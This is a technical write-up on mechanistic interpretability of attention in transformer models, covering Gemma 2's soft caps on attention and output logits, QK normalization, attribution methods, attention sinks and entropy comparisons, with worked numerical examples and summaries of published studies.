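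A direction measured at TransformerLens' `hook_rot_q` already includes the rotary encoding for its position, so it has to be rotated before use at another position. Hooking the norm module's output avoids this. Under layerwise normalization, an edit before the norm also affects the layer's other heads. To isolate one head, an experimenter can compute that head's new scores with the updated denominator and restore the other heads' original scores.

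## Attributing attention through a soft cap

Gemma 2 doesn't normalize its queries and keys, so attributing its attention scores involves no query or key denominators. Each head computes a standard attention score and compresses it with a cap of 50 before the softmax. The cap acts on each score separately through a known function, so an analyst can usually compute its effect exactly.

### From the raw score to the capped score

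Let $t_{ab}$ be the contribution of query-side feature $a$ and key-side feature $b$ to the raw score $s$, with the norm before the attention layer frozen as usual. Then

$$s = \sum_{a,b} t_{ab}, \qquad \phi(s) = c\tanh(s/c), \qquad \phi'(s) = 1 - \tanh^2(s/c),$$

and the softmax receives $\phi(s)$. The raw score is still bilinear, so the feature pairs add up to it exactly. Only the step from $s$ to $\phi(s)$ is curved, with slope $\phi'(s)$.

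| Depth into the cap | Raw score, c = 50 | Capped score | Reduction in value | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10 | 9.87 | 1.3% | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 19.0 | 5.0% | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 33.2 | 17% | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 41.7 | 31% | 0.31 |
| 1.4 | 70 | 44.3 | 37% | 0.22 |

At a raw score of 10, the cap lowers the value by only 1.3% but shrinks the gaps between nearby scores by about 4%. Attention depends on these gaps, so the cap's slope is a better measure of its effect than the change in value.

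The effect is much larger for high scores. Take two keys with raw scores of 60 and 70. The cap turns these into 41.7 and 44.3, so the gap falls from 10 to about 2.6. Without the cap, the second key would get about 22,000 times as much attention as the first. With the cap, it gets about 13 times as much. For any two raw scores, the capped gap is

$$\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_2) = c\tanh\!\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{c}\right)\left(1 - \tanh\frac{s_1}{c}\,\tanh\frac{s_2}{c}\right).$$

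The second factor is what makes the gap depend on where the two scores lie as well as on how far apart they are.

The cap preserves the order of the keys, so raw scores are enough to tell which key a head attends to most, but not how strongly.

Rybakov and colleagues interpret the cap as an adaptive softmax temperature, where a temperature is a number that divides every score. In their example with 16 random scores between −20 and 20, a cap of 10 gives nearly the same attention weights as dividing the scores by 4. The comparison is only approximate because a temperature shrinks all gaps between scores by the same factor, while the cap shrinks the gaps between extreme scores most.

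This difference can reverse the effect of lengthening a query, which always sharpens attention in a standard head. In the example above, doubling the query raises the raw scores to 120 and 140, but the capped scores are 49.2 and 49.6, so the leading key's share of attention falls from 93% to 61%.

### Removing a feature

Predicting the effect of removing a feature takes less work in a soft-capped head than in a head with QK normalization. The analyst subtracts the feature's contribution from each raw score in the row, applies the cap and recomputes the softmax. For the soft-capped head, the only approximation is freezing the norm before the attention layer.

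Dividing the *capped* score among features is harder, because different methods give different answers. Suppose two feature pairs each contribute 30 to a raw score of 60, which the cap reduces to 41.7. Deleting one pair leaves a raw score of 30 and a capped score of 26.9, so each deletion costs 14.8. Multiplying each contribution by the slope at 60 gives only 9.2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each pair 20.8, because for a single capped score it simply divides the total in proportion to the raw contributions:

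$$\mathrm{IG}_{ab} = t_{ab}\,\frac{\phi(s)}{s}.$$

Deleting each pair separately lowers the capped logit by a total of 29.7, but deleting both together lowers it by 41.7. An experimenter might conclude from this that the model has two redundant mechanisms that back each other up, although the curvature of the cap alone produces the difference. It is safer to report the raw contributions and apply the cap only when computing attention weights.

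### Query-only terms no longer cancel

Query-only terms, which cancel in an ordinary softmax, arise when a query feature interacts with something all the keys share, such as their average. Rotary encoding makes these terms vary with the distance between query and key, so in Gemma 2 they are only roughly constant across keys, mainly in the coordinates that rotate slowly.

With a cap, these terms affect how sharply the head attends. Suppose a query-only term contributes 50 to each of the raw scores of 60 and 70. Removing it leaves 10 and 20, which the cap turns into 9.9 and 19.0. The ratio of attention weights rises from 13 to about 9,200, and the weaker key's share drops from 7% to about 0.01%. A query-only feature can therefore make a head's attention more even without favouring any key. It can also sharpen attention if the scores are very negative and the feature moves them towards zero.

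An attribution for Gemma 2 should therefore keep the constant terms that analysts of standard heads often discard, including those from an autoencoder's bias. Subtracting a row's average raw score before the cap also gives the wrong attention weights, although the same step is harmless before an ordinary softmax.

### When the cap can be ignored

If every position that matters has a depth of at most $u$, the slope between any two of their scores is at least $1 - \tanh^2 u$. The cap therefore shrinks a raw gap $g$ by at most $g u^2$, which bounds the error from ignoring the cap.

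A reasonable rule is to ignore the cap when $g u^2$ is below 0.1, where $g$ is the largest gap between positions that matter. This keeps the error in the ratio of any two attention weights to about 10%. With a largest gap of 5, the rule allows depths $u$ up to 0.14, or raw scores between −7 and 7. With a largest gap of 2, it allows raw scores between −11 and 11.

It is sensible to treat the positions that together hold 99.9% of the capped attention as the ones that matter. The cap only narrows gaps between scores, so a key that scores far below the top key with the cap would be even further below it without the cap. The start-of-text token needs a separate check, since many heads put a lot of attention there even when it carries little information. The rule should also hold after any intervention, because steering with a large feature can push scores closer to the cap than in the original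 run.

*Photonic Exponential Approximation via Cascaded TFLN Microring Resonators toward Softmax* (2026), a paper on optical hardware, measured the range of scores in each attention row of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, first over all keys and then over only the keys holding 99.9% of the attention. The 99th percentile of the second range was at most about 9.7. But the range doesn't show how deep into a soft cap the scores would fall, because scores from 0 to 10 have the same range as scores from 60 to 70.

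There seems to be no published measurement of how often Gemma 2's attention scores approach the cap of 50. The closest evidence comes from the first-generation Gemma 2B and 7B models, which had no cap. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) reports the spread of scores in each head when these models processed about 4,000 tokens of code. The average spread was 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B, and the largest was 32.7.

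A cap of 50 would reduce that largest spread only to 31.6 if it were centred on zero, but to 11.6 if the lowest score were 40. We therefore can't tell from the spreads alone whether the cap would matter, even in those models. Gemma 2 was also trained with the cap, so its scores may have grown in ways that an uncapped model's would not.

For Gemma 2's final cap, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found a median depth of 1.4 for the raw output logits in its tests. This result can't replace a measurement of the attention scores, which come from a different computation. Measuring those scores takes little compute. An analyst can record the raw scores on ordinary text, compute each head's attention with and without the cap, and compare the weights. The analyst should report local and global layers separately, since *Gemma 2* describes alternating layers with spans of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

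### Studies that compute attention from weights

A table of the products of each query feature with each key feature contains contributions to the attention score before the cap, so it is correct for Gemma 2 without adjustment. The cap matters when a study converts these contributions into attention.

Liu and Deng (2026) did this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for Llama 3.1-8B, which has no cap. They treated each autoencoder feature as if it were the whole residual stream at a position. For each head in the next layer, they computed the score of every query feature with every key feature and applied a softmax across the key features. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten key features. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of features were query specialists, compared with 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10%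 in Llama.

Liu and Deng apply softmax to uncapped scores. A cap would narrow the gap between the top ten keys and all the others, so including it could lower the Gemma counts but not raise them. They suggest several reasons for Llama's lower figure, including its larger feature dictionary, which creates more competition. The missing cap could also contribute to the difference if the simulated scores are large enough. Including the cap could raise or lower their count of "key hubs", features that attract attention from many queries, because flatter attention can give a key more weight from some queries and less from others.

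Liu and Deng also found that Llama's raw scores were almost all negative on average, and pointed out that this need not matter because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. This argument holds for Llama but would fail for Gemma 2 because of its cap.

Their ablations are stronger evidence than the counts because they measured attention in the running model. In Gemma 2 9B, they removed query specialists one at a time and compared the effect with that of removing a non-specialist feature of similar size, active at the same position. At each of eight layers, removing the specialist changed the selected head's attention more in at least 98% of pairs. The median change, measured by KL divergence (how much two distributions differ), was between 0.010 and 0.246 for specialists and below 0.0003 for the comparison features. If the software applied the cap, these results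 include its effect.

ACC++, the circuit-tracing method of Franco and colleagues, has a similar gap between its calculation and the model. It divides Gemma 2's raw scores exactly, but it omits the cap when it ranks candidates and when it recomputes attention after removing them. A candidate that adds the same amount to every key gets an attribution of exactly zero, although it can affect a capped head. To include the cap, the attribution of candidate $a$ for attention to position $m$ becomes

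$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^1 p_m(\alpha)\Big[\phi'(\alpha s_m)\,t_{a,m} - \sum_j p_j(\alpha)\,\phi'(\alpha s_j)\,t_{a,j}\Big]\,d\alpha,$$

where $t_{a,j}$ is the candidate's contribution to the raw score at position $j$, and $p(\alpha)$ is the softmax of the capped scores after multiplying all raw scores by $\alpha$. Setting every slope to one and leaving out the cap recovers the original formula.

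Omitting the cap can also make the search remove too much. Suppose a row has 20 positions, one with a raw score of 70 and the others at 60. For the name-completion task, Franco and colleagues set the attention threshold at 2.5 divided by the number of positions, which is 0.125 here. If the removals affect only the leading score, a search that omits the cap continues until that score falls below 61.0. In the capped head, the attention weight crosses the threshold at 63.5. The traced circuit could then include components that weren't necessary for the actual head's attention.

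How often this happens depends on the unmeasured depths. A simple check, before removing anything, is to compare the uncapped attention weights with those the model produced. Franco and colleagues tested whether their selected signals influence the running model's answers, and found much weaker effects from random signals. This supports a causal role for the signals, but the experiment didn't test whether the search chose the smallest set.

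### Studies that measure attention in the running model

Circuit studies based on patching don't need a formula for the cap, because the model applies it again after every intervention. *A Implies B* (2024) is the most detailed example for Gemma 2. Its prompts give two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", state which variables are true, and ask about another variable. By changing the variable in the question and patching individual queries, keys and values, the researchers identified four groups of heads in the 9B model. One group finds the relevant rule, another moves information about it, a third finds the relevant fact, and the fourth chooses the first word of the answer.

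On average, one rule-finding head put more than 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the correct rule. A fact-processing head put around 60% on the sentence with the correct fact, counting only attention within the current problem. These weights come from the running model, so they include the cap's effect if the software applied it.

The attention weights don't determine how large the raw lead was. Suppose one key gets 85% of the attention and a single competitor gets the rest. The raw lead is about 1.7 if both scores are near zero, but 6.3 if the competitor's raw score is 60. Extending this circuit to the features behind each head's attention would require the raw scores, since overturning the larger lead would take a much larger change in raw score.

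Averages of measured attention also need no correction for the cap. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages each head's attention from one token type to another over a body of text, then measures how far the head departs from that average in a particular context. Ranking heads by this departure recovered heads already known to support learning from examples in the prompt. The method doesn't depend on how a head computes its weights, so it could be applied to Gemma 2 unchanged.

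## Measuring how sharply heads attend

Analysts often classify heads by how concentrated their attention is. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one position resembles a lookup, while one that spreads its weight evenly resembles an average. Analysts usually measure concentration with the entropy of the attention weights, $H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij}$, in bits. A head that attends equally to $n$ positions has an entropy of $\log_2 n$, so $2^{H_i}$ gives an effective number of positions. QK normalization changes how sharp a head can be and what controls its sharpness, which makes entropies hard to compare across models.

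### Query and key length in a standard head

Writing the dot product in terms of lengths and the angle $\theta_{ij}$ between query and key gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \ln\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{il}} = \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert}{\sqrt d}\Big(\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij} - \lVert k_l\rVert\cos\theta_{il}\Big).$$

The query's length therefore acts as an inverse temperature that varies by token. If one key's logit is 2 higher than another's, the two keys split their attention 88 to 12. Doubling the query's length doubles that gap and changes the split to 98 to 2.

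A key's length multiplies its score with every query. *QUEST* describes this as control over "general" attention, because a query pointing in a random direction is more likely to attend to a long key than to a short one. But if the angle between the query and the key is wider than 90 degrees, lengthening the key lowers its score.

Trained models rely on these lengths. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* exchanged query lengths between tokens in its 190-million-parameter models, as it did with key lengths (described earlier). With standard attention, exchanging query lengths raised the loss by only 0.017, compared with 0.188 for key lengths. Exchanging lengths separately within each head raised it by 0.176 for queries and 0.769 for keys.

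These increases measure how much wrong lengths hurt a model that learned to use length. They don't show that a model needs length signals to predict well. The model with QK normalization had a lower training loss than the standard model of the same size, 3.78 against 3.86.

The normalized model in this experiment used layerwise normalization, which fixes the combined length of all heads' queries but not each head's share. Swapping the overall lengths therefore had almost no effect. Swapping key lengths within each head raised the loss by 0.628, nearly as much as in the standard model, so layerwise-normalized heads still use length as a signal.

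### The bound under headwise normalization

With unit gains, a headwise-normalized score is $\sqrt d$ times a cosine, so it lies within $\sqrt d$ of zero, or about 11.3 for a head of 128 dimensions. Whether that is a tight limit depends on the number of competing keys. If one key scores $\Delta$ above $n-1$ others that all score the same, its attention weight is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

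Suppose one key has a cosine of 0.5 with the query and 9,999 others have a cosine of 0. The first key's score is 5.66, and it gets 2.8% of the attention. Doubling the combined gain (the product of query gain and key gain) doubles that score and raises the key's share to 89%.

| Number of keys | Combined gain 1 | Combined gain 2 | Combined gain 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 22% | 98.8% | More than 99.9% |
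| 10,000 | 2.8% | 89% | More than 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 45% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 7.6% | More than 99.9% |

Real keys don't all have a cosine of zero. In 128 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.09, which corresponds to 1 unit of score at unit gains. The softmax gives extra weight to the keys that happen to score high, so with 9,999 random keys the matching key's expected share is closer to 1.7%. Doubling the gain also doubles this spread in scores, so the share rises to a little over half instead of 89%.

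A head can also attend more sharply if its queries point away from ordinary keys, because attention weights depend only on the gaps between scores. If the 9,999 other keys have a cosine of −0.5 instead of 0, the matching key scores 11.3 higher than they do and gets 89% of the attention, even with unit gains. The largest possible gap is $2\sqrt d$, or 22.6.

A soft cap of 50 imposes almost no limit of this kind, because its range allows any sharpness a head is likely to need. To get half the attention among 10,000 keys, a key needs a capped score 9.2 above the rest. If the others have raw scores of zero, a raw score of 9.3 is enough. The cap does flatten attention when competing scores are all high, as in the earlier example of 60 and 70.

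### Gains as a temperature

If all the gains are equal, their product multiplies every score, so it acts as an inverse temperature. Unlike query length, it is the same for every token, and in common headwise implementations it is also the same for every head in the layer. *QK-Normed MLA* observes that the gains are the main influence on query and key lengths after normalization.

Henry and colleagues saw that cosines alone would be too close together for a softmax to ignore irrelevant words. They multiplied them by a learned number with the starting value

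$$g_0 = \log_2(L^2 - L),$$

where $L$ is the 97.5th percentile of sequence length in the training data. Their sequences were short, with $L$ between 72 and 79, so the scale started at about 12.5. For sequences of 10,000 tokens, the rule would give 26.6. A key at cosine 0.5 among 9,999 at cosine 0 would then get 98% of the attention, compared with 2.8% at the scale of 11.3 that unit gains provide. Standard QK normalization with unit starting gains has no such adjustment for context length, so training has to supply it through the gains or the angles.

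Unequal gains restore some control over the sharpness of individual tokens. After the gain is applied, a normalized query is longer if it points along high-gain coordinates than if it points along low-gain ones. In two dimensions with query gains of 2 and 0.5, a query along the first axis is four times as long as one along the second. *QUEST* criticises QK normalization for giving all tokens the same sharpness, but this is strictly true only if the gains are equal.

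Angles can carry the same information. Suppose a query gains an equally long component in a direction that no key uses. With unit gains, normalization then multiplies its cosine with every key by 0.71, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. A key can also attract most queries by having a component along a direction they share. Both signals use some of the head's limited dimensions, and adding an unused component to a query can only soften its attention.

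This matters for how to read the proof, mentioned earlier, in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, that a normalized score barely responds to rescaling. For a query $r\,a$ with a fixed direction $a$ and a variable size $r$, the norm returns, before the gain,

$$\frac{r\,a}{\sqrt{r^2 c + \epsilon}}, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{d},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant in the denominator, $10^{-6}$ in the paper's models. A query with a root mean square of 1 therefore comes out within about one part in two million of its limiting length. Only queries with a root mean square near 0.001 would keep much trace of their size.

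The proof covers rescaling along a fixed direction. It doesn't rule out that a model trained with the norm learns to encode the same information in the direction.

### Alternatives that keep some length information

*QUEST* normalizes only the keys. Its attention weights are $\mathrm{softmax}(q_i\cdot k_j/\lVert k_j\rVert)$ with no further scaling, so each query's norm sets its softmax temperature, while the ranking of keys depends only on their angles to the query. This would also simplify circuit analysis, because the score is linear in the query and removing a query-side feature changes each score by exactly that feature's contribution. Only changes to the keys require recomputing a norm.

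The paper's strongest result against normalizing both queries and keys comes from an artificial task. In each sequence, one vector came from an unusual distribution, and a small one-layer transformer had to find it and report the label stored with it. In about half the examples, an easier but unreliable cue also marked the answer. Across a range of learning rates and weight decays, *QUEST* learned the correct solution in 58% of runs, while the variants with full QK normalization learned it in about 0%. The unusual vector's length was part of the signal, so any method that discards length is at a disadvantage on this task.

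The differences on real data are smaller. A small image classifier trained for 300 epochs reached 72.6% accuracy with standard attention and 73.4% with *QUEST*. With QK normalization, it reached 72.5% when each head had its own scalar gain, 71.9% when each head had its own gain vector, and 71.6% when all heads shared one gain vector, as in most language models. This fits the idea that heads benefit from separate temperatures, although separate gain vectors scored only 0.3 points higher than a shared one.

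For language, the evidence is mixed. In a 90-million-parameter model, *QUEST* reports a test perplexity of 28.85 with standard attention, 28.62 with QK normalization and 28.48 with its own method. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* reports a different order for its 190-million-parameter models, with 122.8 for standard attention, 116.1 for *QUEST* and 111.8 for QK normalization. QK normalization did better than standard attention in both comparisons, so discarding length did not make these small language models worse.

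The paper's own method, QK-MAP, replaces the input to the query and key projections with sines and cosines of learned linear functions of the residual stream:

$$\Phi(x) = \big[\cos(W_p^Tx + b),\; \sin(W_p^Tx + b)\big].$$

Each sine–cosine pair has a squared length of 1, so the total length is constant, but the values keep changing as $x$ grows. The main version adds a learned multiple of $x$. At 7 billion parameters, the average validation loss was 2.89 with standard attention, 2.90 with QK normalization and 2.86 with QK-MAP. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 55.9%, 55.5% and 56.8%, in the same order. The change would help an analyst little, because the score would be bilinear in $\Phi(x)$ instead of in the residual stream, and applying $\Phi$ to a sum of features doesn't give the sum of $\Phi$ applied to each feature.

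### Long-context experiments

Any harm from lower sharpness should appear mainly in long contexts, where many irrelevant keys compete with a few relevant ones. In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters on 750 billion tokens, with and without QK normalization, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of short and long texts. The two models scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks (48.6 and 48.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge). But on a "needle" test with contexts of 65,536 tokens, where the model must retrieve one sentence inserted into a long, irrelevant text, the standard model scored 9.82 and the normalized one 7.93.

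Yang and colleagues also measured attention from the end of the prompt and found that the model with QK normalization put less on the needle and more on the irrelevant text. They argue that normalization brings the attention scores closer together because it removes information about the lengths of the query and key vectors. They left QK normalization out of the architecture they later developed.

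The largest controlled comparison is OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained on the same data in the same order. Each model saw 140 billion tokens and then 10 billion more with contexts of 64,000 tokens. The models differ in normalization, in how many query heads share a key head, in whether some layers attend only to nearby tokens, and in context length during pretraining. Two pairs differ only in whether they use layerwise QK normalization. Their scores on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, were:

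| Architecture | QK normalization | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like Llama 3 | No | 57.8 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Like Llama 3 | Yes | 59.4 | 55.5 | 51.4 | 42.4 |
| Like OLMo 3, norm before each block | No | 59.6 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 47.8 |
| Like OLMo 3, norm before each block | Yes | 57.2 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 39.1 |

In both pairs, the normalized model does worse relative to the unnormalized one as context length grows. In the Llama-like pair, it is slightly ahead at 8K tokens and 6 points behind at 64K. Changing only the random initialization shifted long-context scores by an average of 7.7% of the range across models, or about 2 points on HELMET at 32K. The 1-point difference between the Llama-like models at that length could therefore be due to chance, but the 7.4-point difference in the other pair is hard to attribute to chance.

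The headwise bound can't explain these losses, because both normalized models in the table use layerwise normalization, where the limit on a single head's scores is much looser. Bertsch and colleagues describe headwise normalization as slightly worse than layerwise, but in their closest matched pair, the headwise model trails by 0.6 points on HELMET at 32K and leads by 2.3 at 64K. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval tasks, it leads by 3.3 points at 32K and 7.4 at 64K. If the bound were the main problem, the headwise model should fall further behind as the context grows.

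When OlmPool models read a document with an inserted needle, all those with QK normalization put less attention on the needle than those without, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' findings. But the amount of attention on the needle was at best slightly correlated with benchmark scores. Bertsch and colleagues also found little difference in retrieval heads, the heads that attend to the needle while the model copies it during generation. Few heads in any of the models behaved this way, perhaps because the models had too little training.

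*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* found a difference in the same direction in much shorter prompts, of 32 to 600 tokens. It measured a signal-to-noise ratio that compares attention on relevant evidence with attention on distractors. With one piece of evidence, the ratio was 0.272 in the standard 7-billion-parameter model and 0.238 in the normalized one. With three pieces, the ratios were nearly equal (0.418 and 0.415).

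### Attention sinks

Many heads send much of their attention to the first token or tokens, whatever those tokens are. Researchers call these positions attention sinks, and a common explanation is that a head uses them to dispose of attention it has no use for. Studies disagree about how much QK normalization weakens them:

| Study | Measure of the sink | Without QK normalization | With QK normalization |
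| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Attention on the first 10 tokens of prompts with 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 35–39% | Much lower |
| Bertsch and colleagues | Attention on the first 100 visible tokens of long documents | Higher | Lower |
| *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* | Attention on the first token, 32-token texts | 22.5% | 21.1% |
| *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* | Attention on the first token, 512-token texts | 3.9% | 4.2% |

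The order in the last two rows flips at 128 tokens. These figures average over all query positions, including early ones that have few tokens to attend to. Even attention would put 12.7% on the first token in a 32-token text and 1.3% in a 512-token text. The measured share falls from 22.5% to 3.9% between those lengths, but it rises from 1.8 to 2.9 times the even share, so the fall doesn't mean that the sink weakened.

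Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why sinks can survive normalization. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models and measured a sink ratio, the share of heads with a strong sink. The ratio was 44.7% in a model with an extra norm on each block's output, and 42.0% when they also applied input normalization only to queries and keys. In pretrained models, they found that the keys of sink tokens are nearly the same on every input and lie in one or two dimensions. In sink heads, ordinary queries point closer to these keys than to other keys. Such a sink depends on direction, which QK normalization preserves.

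The number of dimensions per head had a much larger effect. In standard heads, the sink ratio rose from 4.1% with 8 dimensions to 46.0% with 128, presumably because a larger head has more room to separate sink keys from other keys.

A strong sink isn't necessarily a problem. In OlmPool, models with stronger sinks tended to do better on long contexts, and sink strength accounted for 38% of the variance in scores. QK normalization affects both sink strength and long-context performance, so this correlation doesn't show that the sinks themselves help.

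### Does QK normalization raise or lower entropy?

The two long-context studies contradict each other on entropy. Yang and colleagues report that it is much higher with QK normalization, while Bertsch and colleagues report that it is lower.

Yang and colleagues report attention entropies of 6.02, 6.95 and 7.62 for the standard model at 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 10.71, 12.46 and 14.14 for the normalized model. These values must be in bits, because 10.71 is above the largest possible entropy over 8,000 positions in nats, which is 9.0 (13.0 bits). At 128,000 tokens, the standard model's attention is as spread out as even attention to about 200 positions, and the normalized model's is as spread out as even attention to about 18,000.

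Bertsch and colleagues measured each head's attention entropy at positions 1K, 4K, 16K and 32K in 100 long documents, including books, government reports and legal texts. Models with and without QK normalization formed separate clusters, and those with it had lower entropy. The researchers mention the earlier finding but don't explain the difference.

One likely reason is the order of averaging. Yang and colleagues describe their figure as the entropy of an *aggregated* attention distribution, and the entropy of an average distribution is never lower than the average of the individual entropies. For example, if 32 heads each put all their attention on a different token, every head has an entropy of zero, but their average distribution has an entropy of 5 bits. If QK normalization makes individual heads sharper but more varied in where they attend, average per-head entropy would fall while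 aggregated entropy rose, and both findings would be correct.

Strong sinks would widen this difference. When most heads share a sink, their average distribution also peaks there, which keeps its entropy low. Both studies found a weaker sink with QK normalization, so the aggregated entropy should rise unless the heads move their attention to another shared position.

The per-head measure also depends on where attention goes when it leaves the sink. If a head puts 40% of its attention on a sink and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 tokens, its entropy is 7.0 bits. Spreading all its attention evenly over 50 nearby tokens would lower the entropy to 5.6 bits, while spreading it evenly over 4,000 distant tokens would raise it to 12.0 bits. Yang and colleagues saw more attention on both recent tokens and irrelevant context, so the net effect could differ between models.

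The experiments also used different normalization. Yang and colleagues used layer normalization, which subtracts the mean, and describe it as acting along the head dimension. Most normalized OlmPool models use the layerwise root-mean-square form. Yang and colleagues measured fine-tuned models on needle prompts, whereas the OlmPool measurements come from base models reading ordinary documents. Computing both kinds of entropy on one matched pair from OlmPool would show how much the averaging matters. Bertsch and colleagues released the checkpoints, so this would need no new training.

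Knowing how sharply a head attends would not be enough to determine whether it retrieves well. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024) found that attention entropy was often high at the positions where models failed to retrieve a needle. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) compared heads with and without rotary encoding in mixed models and found that the heads without it had higher entropy but attended to the right place more often. The first study varied the context given to a model, while the second varied the type of head. A head can have high entropy and still deliver the information if, for example, it puts 10% of its attention on the needle and spreads the rest thinly.

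### Comparing heads across models

A fair comparison requires the same documents, query positions and number of visible tokens. Context length alone can reverse a result, as the first-token measurements show. Layers with a limited attention window need a separate comparison, because a head that can attend to only 4,096 tokens can't have an entropy above 12 bits.

Sinks should be separated from the rest before computing entropy. If a single sink token receives a share $m$ of the attention, the total entropy is

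$$H = h(m) + (1-m)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(m) = -m\log_2 m - (1-m)\log_2(1-m),$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling them to sum to one. A head that puts 90% on the sink and spreads 10% evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 1.5 bits. A head that attends equally to three relevant tokens has 1.6 bits. The total entropies are almost the same, but $H_{\text{rest}}$ is 10.0 bits for the first head and, with no sink to remove, 1.6 for the second. Reporting $m$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ separately makes the difference visible. The definition of the sink should also be the same in every model, because the first token, the first 10 and the first 100 can give different answers.

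For a head with a known target, such as a needle or the token that an induction head should find, the target's lead is more informative than entropy. With attention weight $p$ on the target and $n$ visible keys, the lead is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln(n-1),$$

which equals the target's score minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{s}$ over all other keys. In the example with one key at cosine 0.5 and the rest at 0, the lead is 5.66 whether there are 1,000 keys or a million, although the attention weight falls from 22% to 0.03%. The formula needs only the final weights, so it works equally well for standard, normalized and soft-capped heads. If the head has a sink, the analyst should remove it and rescale the other weights first. Otherwise a strong sink can hide a large lead over ordinary tokens.

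Metrics should be computed for each head, and the distribution over heads should be reported alongside the mean. Head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so it is better to match heads by function, for example by taking the ten strongest induction heads in each model. Henry and colleagues compared heatmaps of four same-numbered heads in two models and saw more diffuse attention with normalization, but they acknowledged that the comparison wasn't systematic. The two models also differed widely in quality, scoring 19.4 and 24.3 BLEU.

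Differences in training can outweigh the effect of QK normalization. In Sun and colleagues' standard models, changing only the learning rate moved the sink ratio between 18.6% and 51.5%, and doubling the training data raised it from 46.0% to 63.3%. A comparison between models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 therefore can't show that QK normalization caused a difference in sharpness. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* found concentrated attention far more common in Qwen3-8B than in OLMo 3 7B, although both models use QK normalization.

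Within a single normalized model, an analyst can test whether temperature keeps a head's attention flat by multiplying the layer's query gains by 1.5 during a run, which multiplies every raw score in the layer by 1.5. In the example with 10,000 keys, the matching key's share would rise from 2.8% to 33%, showing that the head scores that key above the others but at too small a scale to concentrate attention on it. A head whose keys all score the same would stay flat. Because heads in a layer usually share the gains, testing one head this way requires leaving the others unchanged.

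## Attributing output logits to components under a final soft cap

Gemma 2 applies its second soft cap to the output logits. With the final norm's denominator frozen, direct logit attribution still splits the raw logit $z_t$ of token $t$ exactly into component contributions, but the token's probability depends on the capped logit $\hat z_t = 30\tanh(z_t/30)$. Gemma 2 also normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so splitting an attention layer's contribution into heads requires freezing that norm's denominator too. The formulas for the cap apply to Gemma 4 checkpoints with a final cap of 30 as well.

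### How much of a contribution gets through

The slope of the cap is $1 - (\hat z_t/30)^2$, which an analyst can compute from the model's ordinary output without knowing the raw logit. The slope is 0.75 at a capped logit of 15 (raw logit 16.5), 0.31 at 25 (raw 36.0) and 0.07 at 29 (raw 61.2). For capped logits between −5 and 5, the slope is at least 0.97 and the cap hardly matters.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the raw logits are 45 for "Paris" and 39 for "Lyon". These values are realistic, since a typical raw logit in the tests in *Whose Effect Is It?* was about 42. The cap reduces the logits to 27.15 and 25.85, so their difference shrinks from 6 to 1.30. This lowers the odds of "Paris" over "Lyon" from 403:1 to about 3.7:1. If these were the only two possible tokens, the probability of "Paris" would fall from 99.8% to 79%.

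Suppose one head adds 3 to the raw logit for "Paris" and nothing to the one for "Lyon", which accounts for half of the raw difference between them. Removing the head lowers the capped logit for "Paris" by only 0.59, to 26.56, which leaves a gap of 0.71 and odds of 2.0 to 1. This divides the odds by 1.8, whereas removing the head without a cap would have divided them by 20.

Raw contributions in Gemma 2 are therefore hard to compare with those in other models. In Qwen3-4B, which has no final cap, one unit of logit difference is one nat of log odds. In the Gemma 2 example, each of the head's three units changes the log odds by about 0.2 nats. The same three units would change them by almost 3 nats in total on a prompt where both raw logits were near zero. Averaging raw contributions over a dataset therefore combines units that have different effects on the log odds.

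Raw contributions are enough to determine which token wins, with no correction for the cap or the final norm's denominator. The norm divides both logits by the same positive number and the cap is an increasing function, so "Paris" stays ahead as long as the raw difference is positive. Subtracting a component's output from the final residual stream therefore reverses the preference only if the component contributed more than the raw difference of 6.

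### Shifts shared by every token

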